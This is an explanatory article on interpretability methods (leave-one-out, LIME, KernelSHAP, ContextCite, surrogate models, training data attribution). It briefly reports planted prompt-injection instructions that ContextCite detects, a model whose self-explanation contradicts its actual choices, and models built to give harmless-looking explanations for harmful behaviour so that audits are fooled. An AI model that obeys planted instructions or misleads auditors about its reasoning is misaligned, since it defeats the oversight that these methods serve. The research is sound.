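# Using one AI model to infer another's training data and how it weights its inputs

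## The two questions and what counts as an answer

Researchers often use one machine-learning model to study another. The model under study is the target, and the model that produces the explanation is the explainer. An explainer can be a simple formula that mimics the target's answers, an open model that stands in for a closed one (a surrogate), a language model that writes its explanation in English, or a statistical model that predicts how the target would have behaved if trained differently. Most of these researchers are trying to answer two questions: which parts of an input drive the target's answer, and which training data led to its behaviour?

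Suppose someone gives a language model a short passage about caciocavallo, a cheese from southern Italy, and asks which country the cheese comes from. The model answers "Italy". The two questions are which sentence of the passage determined that answer and which training documents taught the model to give it. Some of those documents will have taught it to pick a country out of a passage. Others may have taught it that caciocavallo is Italian, in which case it might have answered "Italy" without the passage.

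The word "weights" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Engineers use it for the learned numbers inside a network, which a company publishes when it releases an "open-weight" model. These numbers are also called parameters, which is unambiguous. In everyday speech, to weight something is to give it importance, as when an examiner weights an essay at 40% of the mark. Input importance is weight in this second sense, and it means how much a part of the input changes the output. Parameters stay the same across prompts, while the importance of a sentence depends on what someone asks about it.

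### Parameters, activations, gradients and log-odds

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). To set the model's parameters, a training program runs it on text from a huge collection, checks the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. For example, training on a document that contains "caciocavallo comes from Italy" raises the probability of "Italy" after "caciocavallo comes from". The loss measures the model's error and is high when the model gave the true next word a low probability. Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand worked questions and answers that turn a general text predictor into an assistant.

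The program finds the direction of each adjustment from a gradient, which is a slope. If raising one parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that parameter is 2, so the program lowers it. Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this takes only one or a few passes through the network, while removing a hundred words in turn takes at least a hundred. However, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

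Activations are the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A question about cheese and one about tax law pass through the same parameters but produce different activations.

The log-odds of one answer over another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives "true" 90% and "false" 10%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are about 2.2. Even odds give 0. If the probability of "true" rises from 90% to 99%, the log-odds rise to about 4.6, so they show a large change in confidence even when the answer stays the same.

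### The removal test

The answer to each question is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A sentence in the input matters if removing it changes the output, and a training example matters if a model trained without it would behave differently. Removing something to see what changes is called ablation, and researchers apply it to inputs, datasets and parts of a network.

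For inputs the procedure is short. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran it on BoolQ, a benchmark of passages with true-or-false questions. They recorded the model's log-odds for the full prompt, deleted one sentence, and recorded the log-odds again. The importance of sentence $i$ in prompt $x$ is the difference,

$$a_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell$ stands for the log-odds and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the prompt without that sentence. A prompt with $N$ sentences needs $N+1$ runs. BoolQ's 3,270 prompts contained 27,516 such segments, so one model needed about 31,000 runs. That sounds like a lot, but four models took only two to four hours per benchmark on a single graphics processor.

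The experimenter can also edit the input instead of deleting from it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. When explaining a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two arguments `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. So the names caused the error. Which code in Gemma's training data led it to rely on such names is a separate question, which Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude from what they mean by an explanation.

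The *DATE-LM* (2025) benchmark shows that the same logic works on training data. Some corrupted training examples state that the same cheese, caciocavallo, was created in Canada, and the model learns to repeat this. Competing methods then rank the training examples by their presumed responsibility for the false answer. The experimenters remove the ten highest-ranked examples for each such subject, retrain the model, and count how often it still gives the false answer. It did so less often when purpose-built methods had chosen the ten examples than when simpler baselines had.

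Estimating such contributions is called training data attribution, and the quantity it estimates is influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define it in a form that, for removal, comes to

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[B(\theta_{\text{without}}) - B(\theta_{\text{with}})\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters after training with or without the example, and $B$ is the behaviour we measure, such as the log-odds of "Canada". The result is negative if the example had been supporting the behaviour. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training runs, needed because randomness in training makes two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models.

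Testing the effect of a training document takes far more computation than testing the effect of a passage in the prompt. Deleting a sentence from the passage leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and one more query shows the effect. A training document can't be deleted from the finished model in the same way. Each training update starts from the parameters that earlier documents helped set, so a document's effect is spread through the network and mixed with the effects of everything that came later. The direct way to learn what the model would have been without the document is to train it again without that document. Testing every document individually takes as many training runs as there are documents, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names both the amount of computation and the randomness of training as obstacles for large models. Much of the field therefore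 looks for substitutes, such as influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a document.

Removing one thing at a time also underestimates the importance of redundant items, in both the input and the training data. If two sentences of the passage both say that the cheese is Italian, deleting either one changes little, so both appear unimportant. The same happens with duplicate training documents. Removing items in combination solves this, but $n$ training examples have $2^n$ subsets, and each subset tested requires another training run.

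"Behaves differently" also needs a precise definition. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres but would have said 3,475,000 metres without a certain document. The document contributed nothing if we measure the change in meaning, but it may have contributed a good deal if we measure the change in loss. Li and colleagues found that such choices matter even when there is no estimation error. On an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation, the ranking of training examples changed substantially when they measured the model's raw score for an answer instead of its loss, and it changed again when they gave an example extra emphasis instead of removing it. Two attribution methods may therefore disagree because they measure different things.

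Causing an answer is also different from supporting it. Any encyclopedia supports the claim that caciocavallo is Italian, even if the model making the claim never processed it. Worledge and colleagues call such sources corroborative and the ones that produced the answer contributive. Only contributive sources pass the removal test. The difference is clearest when the model is wrong. *ContextCite* (2024), which deals with passages supplied to the model, notes that a contributive method should identify the fact the model misinterpreted, even though that fact doesn't support the wrong answer.

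### Four levels of access

What an explainer can do depends on what it can see of the target.

| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Edit the input, ask again many times and count the changed answers; fit a simple formula to the answers; ask the target to explain itself |
| Answer probabilities | Measure the shift in log-odds after each deletion; compare an open surrogate with the target on the same scale |
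| Activations and parameters | Compute gradients; ablate parts of the network; pass activations to an explainer that describes them; fine-tune the target |
| Training data | Retrain without chosen examples; search the data for likely sources; given the parameters too, estimate influence from gradients |

The literature on auditing AI systems has its own names for these kinds of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as probabilities) and white-box access (everything inside the model). They class training data, documentation and source code as outside-the-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise count training data as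 information about a model rather than access to the model.

That separation matters in practice because someone with the access needed for the second-to-last row of the table may still lack the access needed for the last. White-box access typically covers the parameters, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Someone who downloads an open model can compute every activation in it but may have no way to retrain it with a given document left out.

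Companies differ most in whether they give users probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in their comparison, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them. Companies have some reason for caution, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. The removal test still works with answers only, as the `randomNum` case shows, but it needs more queries. That case took thirty responses per version of the prompt, where a single run with probabilities would have given a graded score.

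### Explanations that predict and explanations that persuade

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper's example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns to sound like a person explaining something, but it isn't trained to match the reasoning of the model it is supposed to explain.

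Language models that explain their own answers raise the same worry. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argued from how the models work that such an explanation cannot reflect the process that produced the answer, because it is only another run of the text predictor, with no access to that process. Later researchers have found ways to test this claim by measurement.

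They ask what an explanation predicts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In their experiments another language model plays the observer. It sees a question (whether a described patient has heart disease, say), the target's answer, and a similar question in which one or two details differ. It guesses the target's answer to the new question, first without the target's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

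$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

A rise from 70% to 80% correct scores one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They therefore carry some information, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Sarkar's conclusion. But between 5% and 15% of them led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

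The subtraction in that formula matters because an observer who knows how language models generally behave gets many answers right without an explanation. Such guesses are prior-driven, meaning they reflect expectations about models in general and not evidence from this target. Explanations can be prior-driven too. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained. They take the drop as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Either way, most of the predictive value came from text that an outsider could write after seeing only the question and the answer.

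A useful check must also be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this, and cites earlier work on methods that give the same output after the target's parameters are randomised, and so do not describe the model. It also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, giving an explanation credit in proportion to the predictions it gets right.

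This matters for surrogates because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A true-or-false answer carries very little information, and a model can reach it in many ways. Two models may both answer "Italy", one because it read the first sentence of the passage and the other because it learned the fact in training. Deleting that sentence would change only the first model's answer.

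Chlenski and colleagues measured how far this happens across eleven models using $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to another's accounts for. The median over pairs of models was 0.72 for the log-odds of the answers and 0.45 for the importance of individual sentences. Measurement noise does not explain the lower figure, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better. Much of the apparent agreement on answers came from models telling true statements from false ones. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the medians were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for sentence importance, and among the "false" ones the gap disappeared. The figure for sentence importance hardly changes when the questions are separated this way.

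## Fitting a simple model to another model's answers

Deleting one sentence at a time, which researchers call leave-one-out, underrates sentences that repeat each other. An alternative is to delete many random combinations, record the target's answer each time, and fit a simple formula that predicts the answer from the parts that remain. The formula acts as a surrogate for the target on that one input, and its coefficients serve as measures of input importance. (The same regression works with training examples in place of sentences.)

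### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it needs only the target's outputs, so the target can be any classifier. For a piece of text it works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
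2. Run the target on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy missing two words counts for more than a copy missing forty.
4. Fit a linear formula that adds up one coefficient for each word present, using only a few words.
5. Read the coefficients. A coefficient of 0.2 means that the word's presence adds about 0.2 to the probability.

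Written as an optimisation problem, the explanation of input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

- $f$ is the target, and $f(z)$ is its output on an altered copy $z$.
- $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words $z$ keeps.
- $g$ is a candidate formula and $G$ is the set of formulas allowed, here the linear ones.
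- $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is the closeness weight, or kernel. $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and a larger width $\sigma$ lets distant copies count for more.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the formula's squared error over all the copies, weighted by closeness.
- $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text it is zero if the formula uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more.

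Finding the best $K$ words exactly would require trying every possible set of $K$ words. LIME approximates this by choosing words with Lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the remaining words by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

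In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held out from training. For one message, LIME gave high coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier relied on "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the "Atheism" class. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources, but its accuracy score didn't show this.

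The explanation can only include the parts someone chose to remove. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single region of the picture is responsible, so graying out regions won't reveal the cause. A linear formula may also fit badly even close to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest measuring its error on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

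### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose a target outputs 1 (yes) if its prompt contains sentence A or sentence B, and 0 (no) otherwise. If the prompt contains both, deleting A leaves B, so the output stays at 1 and A's importance is $1 - 1 = 0$. The same goes for B. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sentences an importance of zero, although deleting both would change the answer to no.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this differently. It is the average change in the output when a sentence is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sentences to an empty prompt. Whichever of A and B is added first changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each sentence averages 0.5.

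For an input with a set $F$ of $M$ parts, the general formula for part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the target's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. For sentence A there are two possible sets $S$, the empty one and the one containing B, so $\phi_A = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$.

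Both numbers are correct. Leave-one-out measures whether deleting A from this prompt would change the output, and it would not. The Shapley value divides the credit for turning a no into a yes between A and B.

Which question matters depends on the use. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want to pay publishers whose pages a search engine uses to write its answers. They use a form of the Shapley value because, under leave-one-out, two publishers who supplied the same fact would both get nothing. Leave-one-out is better for someone trying to shorten a prompt, because it correctly shows that either sentence can be removed, although it doesn't show that one of them has to stay.

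The Shapley value also loses information, because it can't show whether texts are substitutes or complements. Suppose the target says yes only when both A and B are present. Leave-one-out now gives each sentence 1, since deleting either one flips the answer, but the Shapley values are still 0.5 each, the same as when either sentence was enough. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a language model's output back to passages in a long context, calls these two cases the existence game (any one text is enough) and the unanimity game (all are needed). It proves that a group containing a decisive text gets a Shapley value above zero in both, which makes the Shapley value good for finding the texts involved.

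### What KernelSHAP changes in the regression

Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^M$ runs of the target, or about a million for twenty sentences. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression produces them if one changes its settings. They called the result KernelSHAP. It drops the complexity penalty $\Omega$ and replaces the closeness kernel with

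$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of parts present. With ten sentences, a copy that keeps nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014, and a copy that keeps only one gets 0.1 again. LIME's kernel would give that last copy almost no weight, because it is so far from the original. The new kernel favours nearly full and nearly empty inputs because those show most clearly what a single part does on its own.

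The weight is infinite at $|z'| = 0$ and $|z'| = M$, so the formula must be exactly right for the empty input and the full one. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes this as two constraints: the starting value must equal $v(\varnothing)$, and the starting value plus all the coefficients must equal $v(F)$. The coefficients therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs.

Lundberg and Lee justify these settings with a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties together: the contributions add up to the output, an absent part gets no credit, and a part's credit never falls when the target changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings violate the first or the third. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the formula will predict the target well on partly deleted inputs, and the formula's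 predictions there are often poor.

### Sentences as inputs and text as output

A language model's prompt may contain thousands of words, so researchers usually remove whole sentences or documents. The output is text, so they also need a numerical measure of it for the regression to fit. *ContextCite* keeps the model's original response fixed and measures its probability after each deletion. This probability is the product of the response's token probabilities, and the regression uses its log-odds because they have no upper or lower limit.

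The rest of the procedure is close to LIME. ContextCite keeps or drops each sentence with equal chance, computes the log-odds of the original response for each shortened context, and fits a linear formula with Lasso. Unlike LIME, it gives every shortened context the same weight, however many sentences are missing. One example used a context of 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica and only 32 deletion patterns. Two sentences were responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear formula fitted well.

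Thirty-two patterns are enough for 98 sentences because few sentences usually matter. In sparse regression theory, if $k$ of $d$ sentences affect the response, the number of patterns needed is around $k \log d$, so doubling the length of the context adds few patterns. The user can also ask about one statement within the response, and can reuse the same 32 runs for every statement.

The method can expose text that an attacker has planted. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents given to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Of the 91 attacks that worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in 90. ContextCite does less well when one part of a response follows from another. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence depends on the first, which stays in the response during the test. Deleting the birth date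 from the context may then appear to have no effect on the stated age.

ContextCite needs the target's probabilities, which some companies withhold. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) stresses this drawback and compares methods under a fixed limit on queries. One of its checks deletes part of the context, generates a new response, and measures how much the meaning has changed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME in a similar way, scoring each deletion by how much the generated text degrades.

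### Three ways the coefficients mislead

The first problem is that the coefficients depend on which inputs the experimenter tries and how much weight each one gets. The A-or-B target has four possible prompts: neither sentence, A alone, B alone, and both. If all four have equal weight, a least-squares fit gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.5. Suppose the weights instead come from LIME's kernel, with distance measured as the number of deleted sentences and the width $\sigma$ chosen so that one deletion halves a prompt's weight. Because the distance is squared, two deletions cut the weight to one sixteenth, and the coefficients fall to 0.14. As the kernel narrows further, they approach zero, which is the leave-one-out result. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore determines which of the two questions the explanation answers.

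Comparisons of real methods support this. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) replaced LIME's kernel with the Shapley one and found that the credit for non-linear effects changed significantly. With the same number of deletions, ContextCite's equal weighting picked out more influential sentences than KernelSHAP's weighting did. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general method for approximating a model near an input, in which the user chooses the type of formula, the perturbations and the error measure. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that each LIME explanation rests on a random sample of altered inputs, so chance adds to the variation.

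Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, which researchers should report along with the scores. A user who sees only one ranking cannot tell that another reasonable choice would have reordered it.

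The altered inputs can also be unlike anything the target was trained on. ContextCite deletes about half of an article, leaving gaps throughout. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence removes a fact about Charlie but also makes "He" refer to John, so the measured effect combines both changes. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces missing words with a mask symbol, which turns "The sequel truly elevated the original" into "The sequel [mask] [mask] the original". The target's output on such a fragment may reflect how it handles fragments more than how it processed the full sentence. A developer can also build a model to mislead audits of this kind by giving harmless-looking explanations for harmful behaviour.

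Correlated inputs cause a third problem, because "absent" then has more than one reasonable meaning. Imagine a lending model that approves applicants with high incomes and ignores their region. Half of all applicants have high incomes and live in the north, and the rest have lower incomes and live in the south. The model approves a northern applicant with a high income. To find the effect of income, one must decide what the model would output if it were given only the region.

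One option is to fill in the missing income at random from all applicants. The expected output is then 0.5 whatever the region, so income gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and region gets 0. The other option is to fill it in from applicants in the same region. Since every northerner has a high income, the expected output is then 1, and income and region get 0.25 each. The first result describes what the model computes, while the second describes what information predicts its output. An auditor checking for discrimination by region could reach opposite conclusions from the two results.

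Lundberg and Lee defined their values in the second way. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) write in *midr* that software often uses the first way because the second is hard to estimate from data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. Random filling also produces impossible cases, such as a southerner with a high income. Discussing a related technique, Asashiba and colleagues warn that averaging over such cases can distort the estimated effects.

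*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to retrieved documents and acknowledges that the method's independence assumption is unrealistic, since documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. In ContextCite, this overlap could make the linear formula a bad fit.

### How well the formulas predict new deletions

An experimenter can test a fitted formula on deletions that were not used to fit it. The usual measure for language models is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For each new deletion pattern, the experimenter adds up the coefficients of the remaining sentences. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the response, so a score of 1 means the formula ranked every pattern correctly.

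Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured it for three open models on five datasets. ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97. *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates leave-one-out with less computation, partly by substituting a smaller language model for the target, scored between 0.72 and 0.94. TracLLM, which repeatedly splits the context in two and keeps the most influential pieces, scored between 0.62 and 0.82. TokenShapley, which compares activations instead of deleting text, scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

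These figures make ContextCite look somewhat better than it is, because the test resembles the task its formula was fitted to. Trinh and colleagues also measured how much removing the highest-scoring sentence lowers the response's log-probability, a test that suits leave-one-out. For the model Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the drop was 99.8 for AttriBoT and 61.7 for ContextCite.

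A formula can also have a high LDS and still make large errors, because LDS measures only how well the predictions match the order of the true outputs. For the A-or-B target, the equally weighted fit predicts outputs of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, while the true outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Its LDS is 0.82, even though every prediction is off by 0.25 and the formula misses the redundancy between A and B. So an LDS of around 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the formula has captured how sentences work together.

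Butler and colleagues use a stricter measure, $R^2$, which takes the size of errors into account. A perfect formula scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. They tested each explanation on 1,000 new deletion patterns per input. Linear formulas fitted with Lasso improved at first as the number of queries grew, but then levelled off because they could not represent combinations.

They also cite earlier tests in which SHAP scored below zero. One likely reason is that KernelSHAP forces the formula to be exact for full and empty inputs, so all the error falls on the inputs in between. If a prompt has three interchangeable sentences, any one of which produces a yes, each gets a Shapley value of one third. The formula then predicts 0.33 for a prompt with only one of them, where the true output is 1, and its $R^2$ over all eight possible prompts is about −0.9. Shapley values may still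 divide credit fairly in such a case, but they poorly predict the effect of deleting sentences.

The remedy is to add interaction terms, which count only when certain parts are present together. The A-or-B target is exactly $A + B - AB$, so one such term removes all the error. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few interactions that matter. In a context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. ProxySPEX first fits small decision trees to the target's answers, then extracts the interactions from them. It predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than linear formulas on average. However, its explanations are longer. On two of the tasks, it needed about 200 terms to match the full set of trees, far more than a person can easily take in.

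These scores are harder to interpret when the model has already learned the relevant facts in training. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents about computer security, then put passages from the same documents into the prompt. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards. The researchers count this as a failure because the passages still support the answer. But the lower scores are correct by the removal test, because removing a passage has little effect if the model has already learned the fact. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned what it says. Trinh and colleagues adapted four methods to distinguish already learned passages from new ones, and the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

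Costs vary more than accuracy does. For a context of 100 sentences, the approximate numbers of runs are as follows.

| Method | Runs of the target |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in its published tests |
| Leave-one-out | 101, including one for the full context |
| KernelSHAP, at ten runs per part | 1,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ |

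Even the least demanding of these methods takes a lot of computation when the text is long. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of actions in conversations with AI agents, used 64 runs over the conversation for each ContextCite explanation. Methods based on attention, the internal scores that determine how much each token uses information from earlier ones, needed only one run. But attention is less reliable. In ContextCite's tests, it performed almost as well as the fitted formula for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

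In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the context. Their proof assumes that effects shrink quickly as combinations get larger. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only answers. They tried it on Llama-3.2-1B with twelve short passages, one of which contained the answer, and the estimated effects did shrink over the four sizes of combination they measured. They acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn may be faster at that scale.

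## Using an open model to explain a closed one

Deleting parts of an input and fitting a formula to the results can take a thousand runs of the target model, and the company behind a closed model charges for each one. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to shorten a GPT-4o prompt by removing worked examples that contribute little. Using LIME to explain 50 test questions, at 1,000 queries each, takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100, which may be more than the shorter prompt would save. The company also keeps the model's activations and parameters private, which rules out gradients and other internal measurements. A small open model avoids both problems, since it runs on one consumer graphics card and anyone can inspect its internals.

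The resulting explanation describes the open model. It applies to the closed one only if both models respond to changes in the input in the same way. Liu and colleagues base this assumption on what they call homogeneity, the tendency of language models to behave similarly on similar inputs. But two models can give similar answers while relying on different sentences in the input.

### Testing a cheap model before relying on it

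Liu and colleagues therefore test the cheap model first. Before starting a task, they explain up to 50 inputs with both models, using LIME or KernelSHAP. For each input they measure how often the formula fitted to the cheap model predicts the target's answer on altered copies ($q_{\text{cheap}}$), and how often the formula fitted to the target does ($q_{\text{target}}$). The cheap model passes if the average of

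$$q_{\text{cheap}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{target}}$$

is above zero with 99% confidence, so its formulas must be at least 90% as accurate as the target's own. From then on, they use the cheap explanation for any input to which both models give the same answer. When the answers differ, they pay for an explanation from the target.

Liu and colleagues tried this on twelve models, from a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion. On average, 98.9% of the cheap models that passed did meet the 90% standard on the whole dataset. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they put the cost at 9.5% of explaining the target directly. The saving depends on how often the models agree. With the cheap models running locally, explaining GPT-4o cost about 7% of the usual amount for film reviews but 18% for exam questions, where more of the inputs went back to GPT-4o.

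However, a formula can score high on accuracy without showing which words matter, because deleting a few words from a film review usually doesn't change the target's verdict. If the target still answers "positive" on 85% of the altered copies, a formula that always predicts "positive" scores 85%. Two models' formulas can also both score well and still rank the words differently.

Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding, practical test. They put worked examples into GPT-4o's prompts, ranked them by a Qwen model's KernelSHAP scores, and removed the lowest-ranked ones for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 55% of the examples, compared with 60% using GPT-4o's own scores. They describe this as 91.7% of the best achievable result, but removing examples at random already reached 46%. The improvement over random removal with Qwen's scores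 was therefore about two thirds of the improvement with GPT-4o's own.

Explanations from a cheaper model identified corrupted examples in a prompt nearly as well as GPT-4o's own explanations did. The researchers added misleading examples to a sentiment-classification prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example that the explanations gave a negative score. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% using the cheaper model's scores and 94.2% using GPT-4o's, compared with 87.1% after removing examples at random.

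### Scoring a closed model's response with an open one

ContextCite doesn't work when a company withholds its model's probabilities. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) take the probabilities from a different model instead. They query the closed model (GPT-4o-mini in their tests) once and save its response. They then give an open model, Qwen-8B, many masked versions of the prompt, each followed by that response, and record how much its probabilities for the response change. As in LIME, they fit a linear formula to these changes and give more weight to versions close to the original prompt. They measure closeness with Qwen-8B's internal representations of the words and their positions, so that masking one word doesn't make all the later words count as changed.

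The main test compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that queries the closed model again for every masked prompt. The researchers marked by hand the five most influential words in each of 50 exam questions, then measured how well each method identified them. With 60 masked prompts each, RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.508 and gSMILE 0.368, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. A second score measures how well each method ranks the marked words above the others, and a random ranking would score 0.5. RoPE-LIME scored 0.563, slightly above chance, and gSMILE scored 0.431, below it.

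These labels record which words a person expects to matter. Picov and Goru did not delete the words and query GPT-4o-mini again, so the comparison measures plausibility but doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. RoPE-LIME may also have done better because probabilities are less noisy than gSMILE's regenerated text, which can change a lot after a small edit.

A larger test used HotpotQA, a set of questions with annotated supporting sentences. For questions with six to eight sentences, RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.546, compared with 0.302 for leave-one-out. But Picov and Goru chose the best of several settings for each length using the same questions they reported scores on, which favours their method. The test also involved no closed model.

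### Training a surrogate on the target's responses

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a surrogate called ESCI, which is trained on the target's responses rather than being an existing language model. It has 181 million parameters, and collecting its training data takes 20,000 queries to the target. One network learns to give each pair of prompt and response a number called an energy, which is low when the two belong together. During training, it compares real pairs with false ones. Some false pairs contain a response by a person or another model, so the network learns the target's style. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the response to another, so it also learns which sentences go together.

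The mismatched parts were essential. When trained on style alone, the network ranked a response's true source sentence above a distractor on the same topic only 57% of the time, barely above chance. Training with both kinds of false pair raised this to 95%.

A second network then learns to select sentences from the prompt. Its training rewards selections that have low energy with the response sentence being explained, as long as the sentences left out have high energy with it. Once trained, the network explains prompts without querying the target. LIME needs 1,000 queries per prompt in the same setting, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

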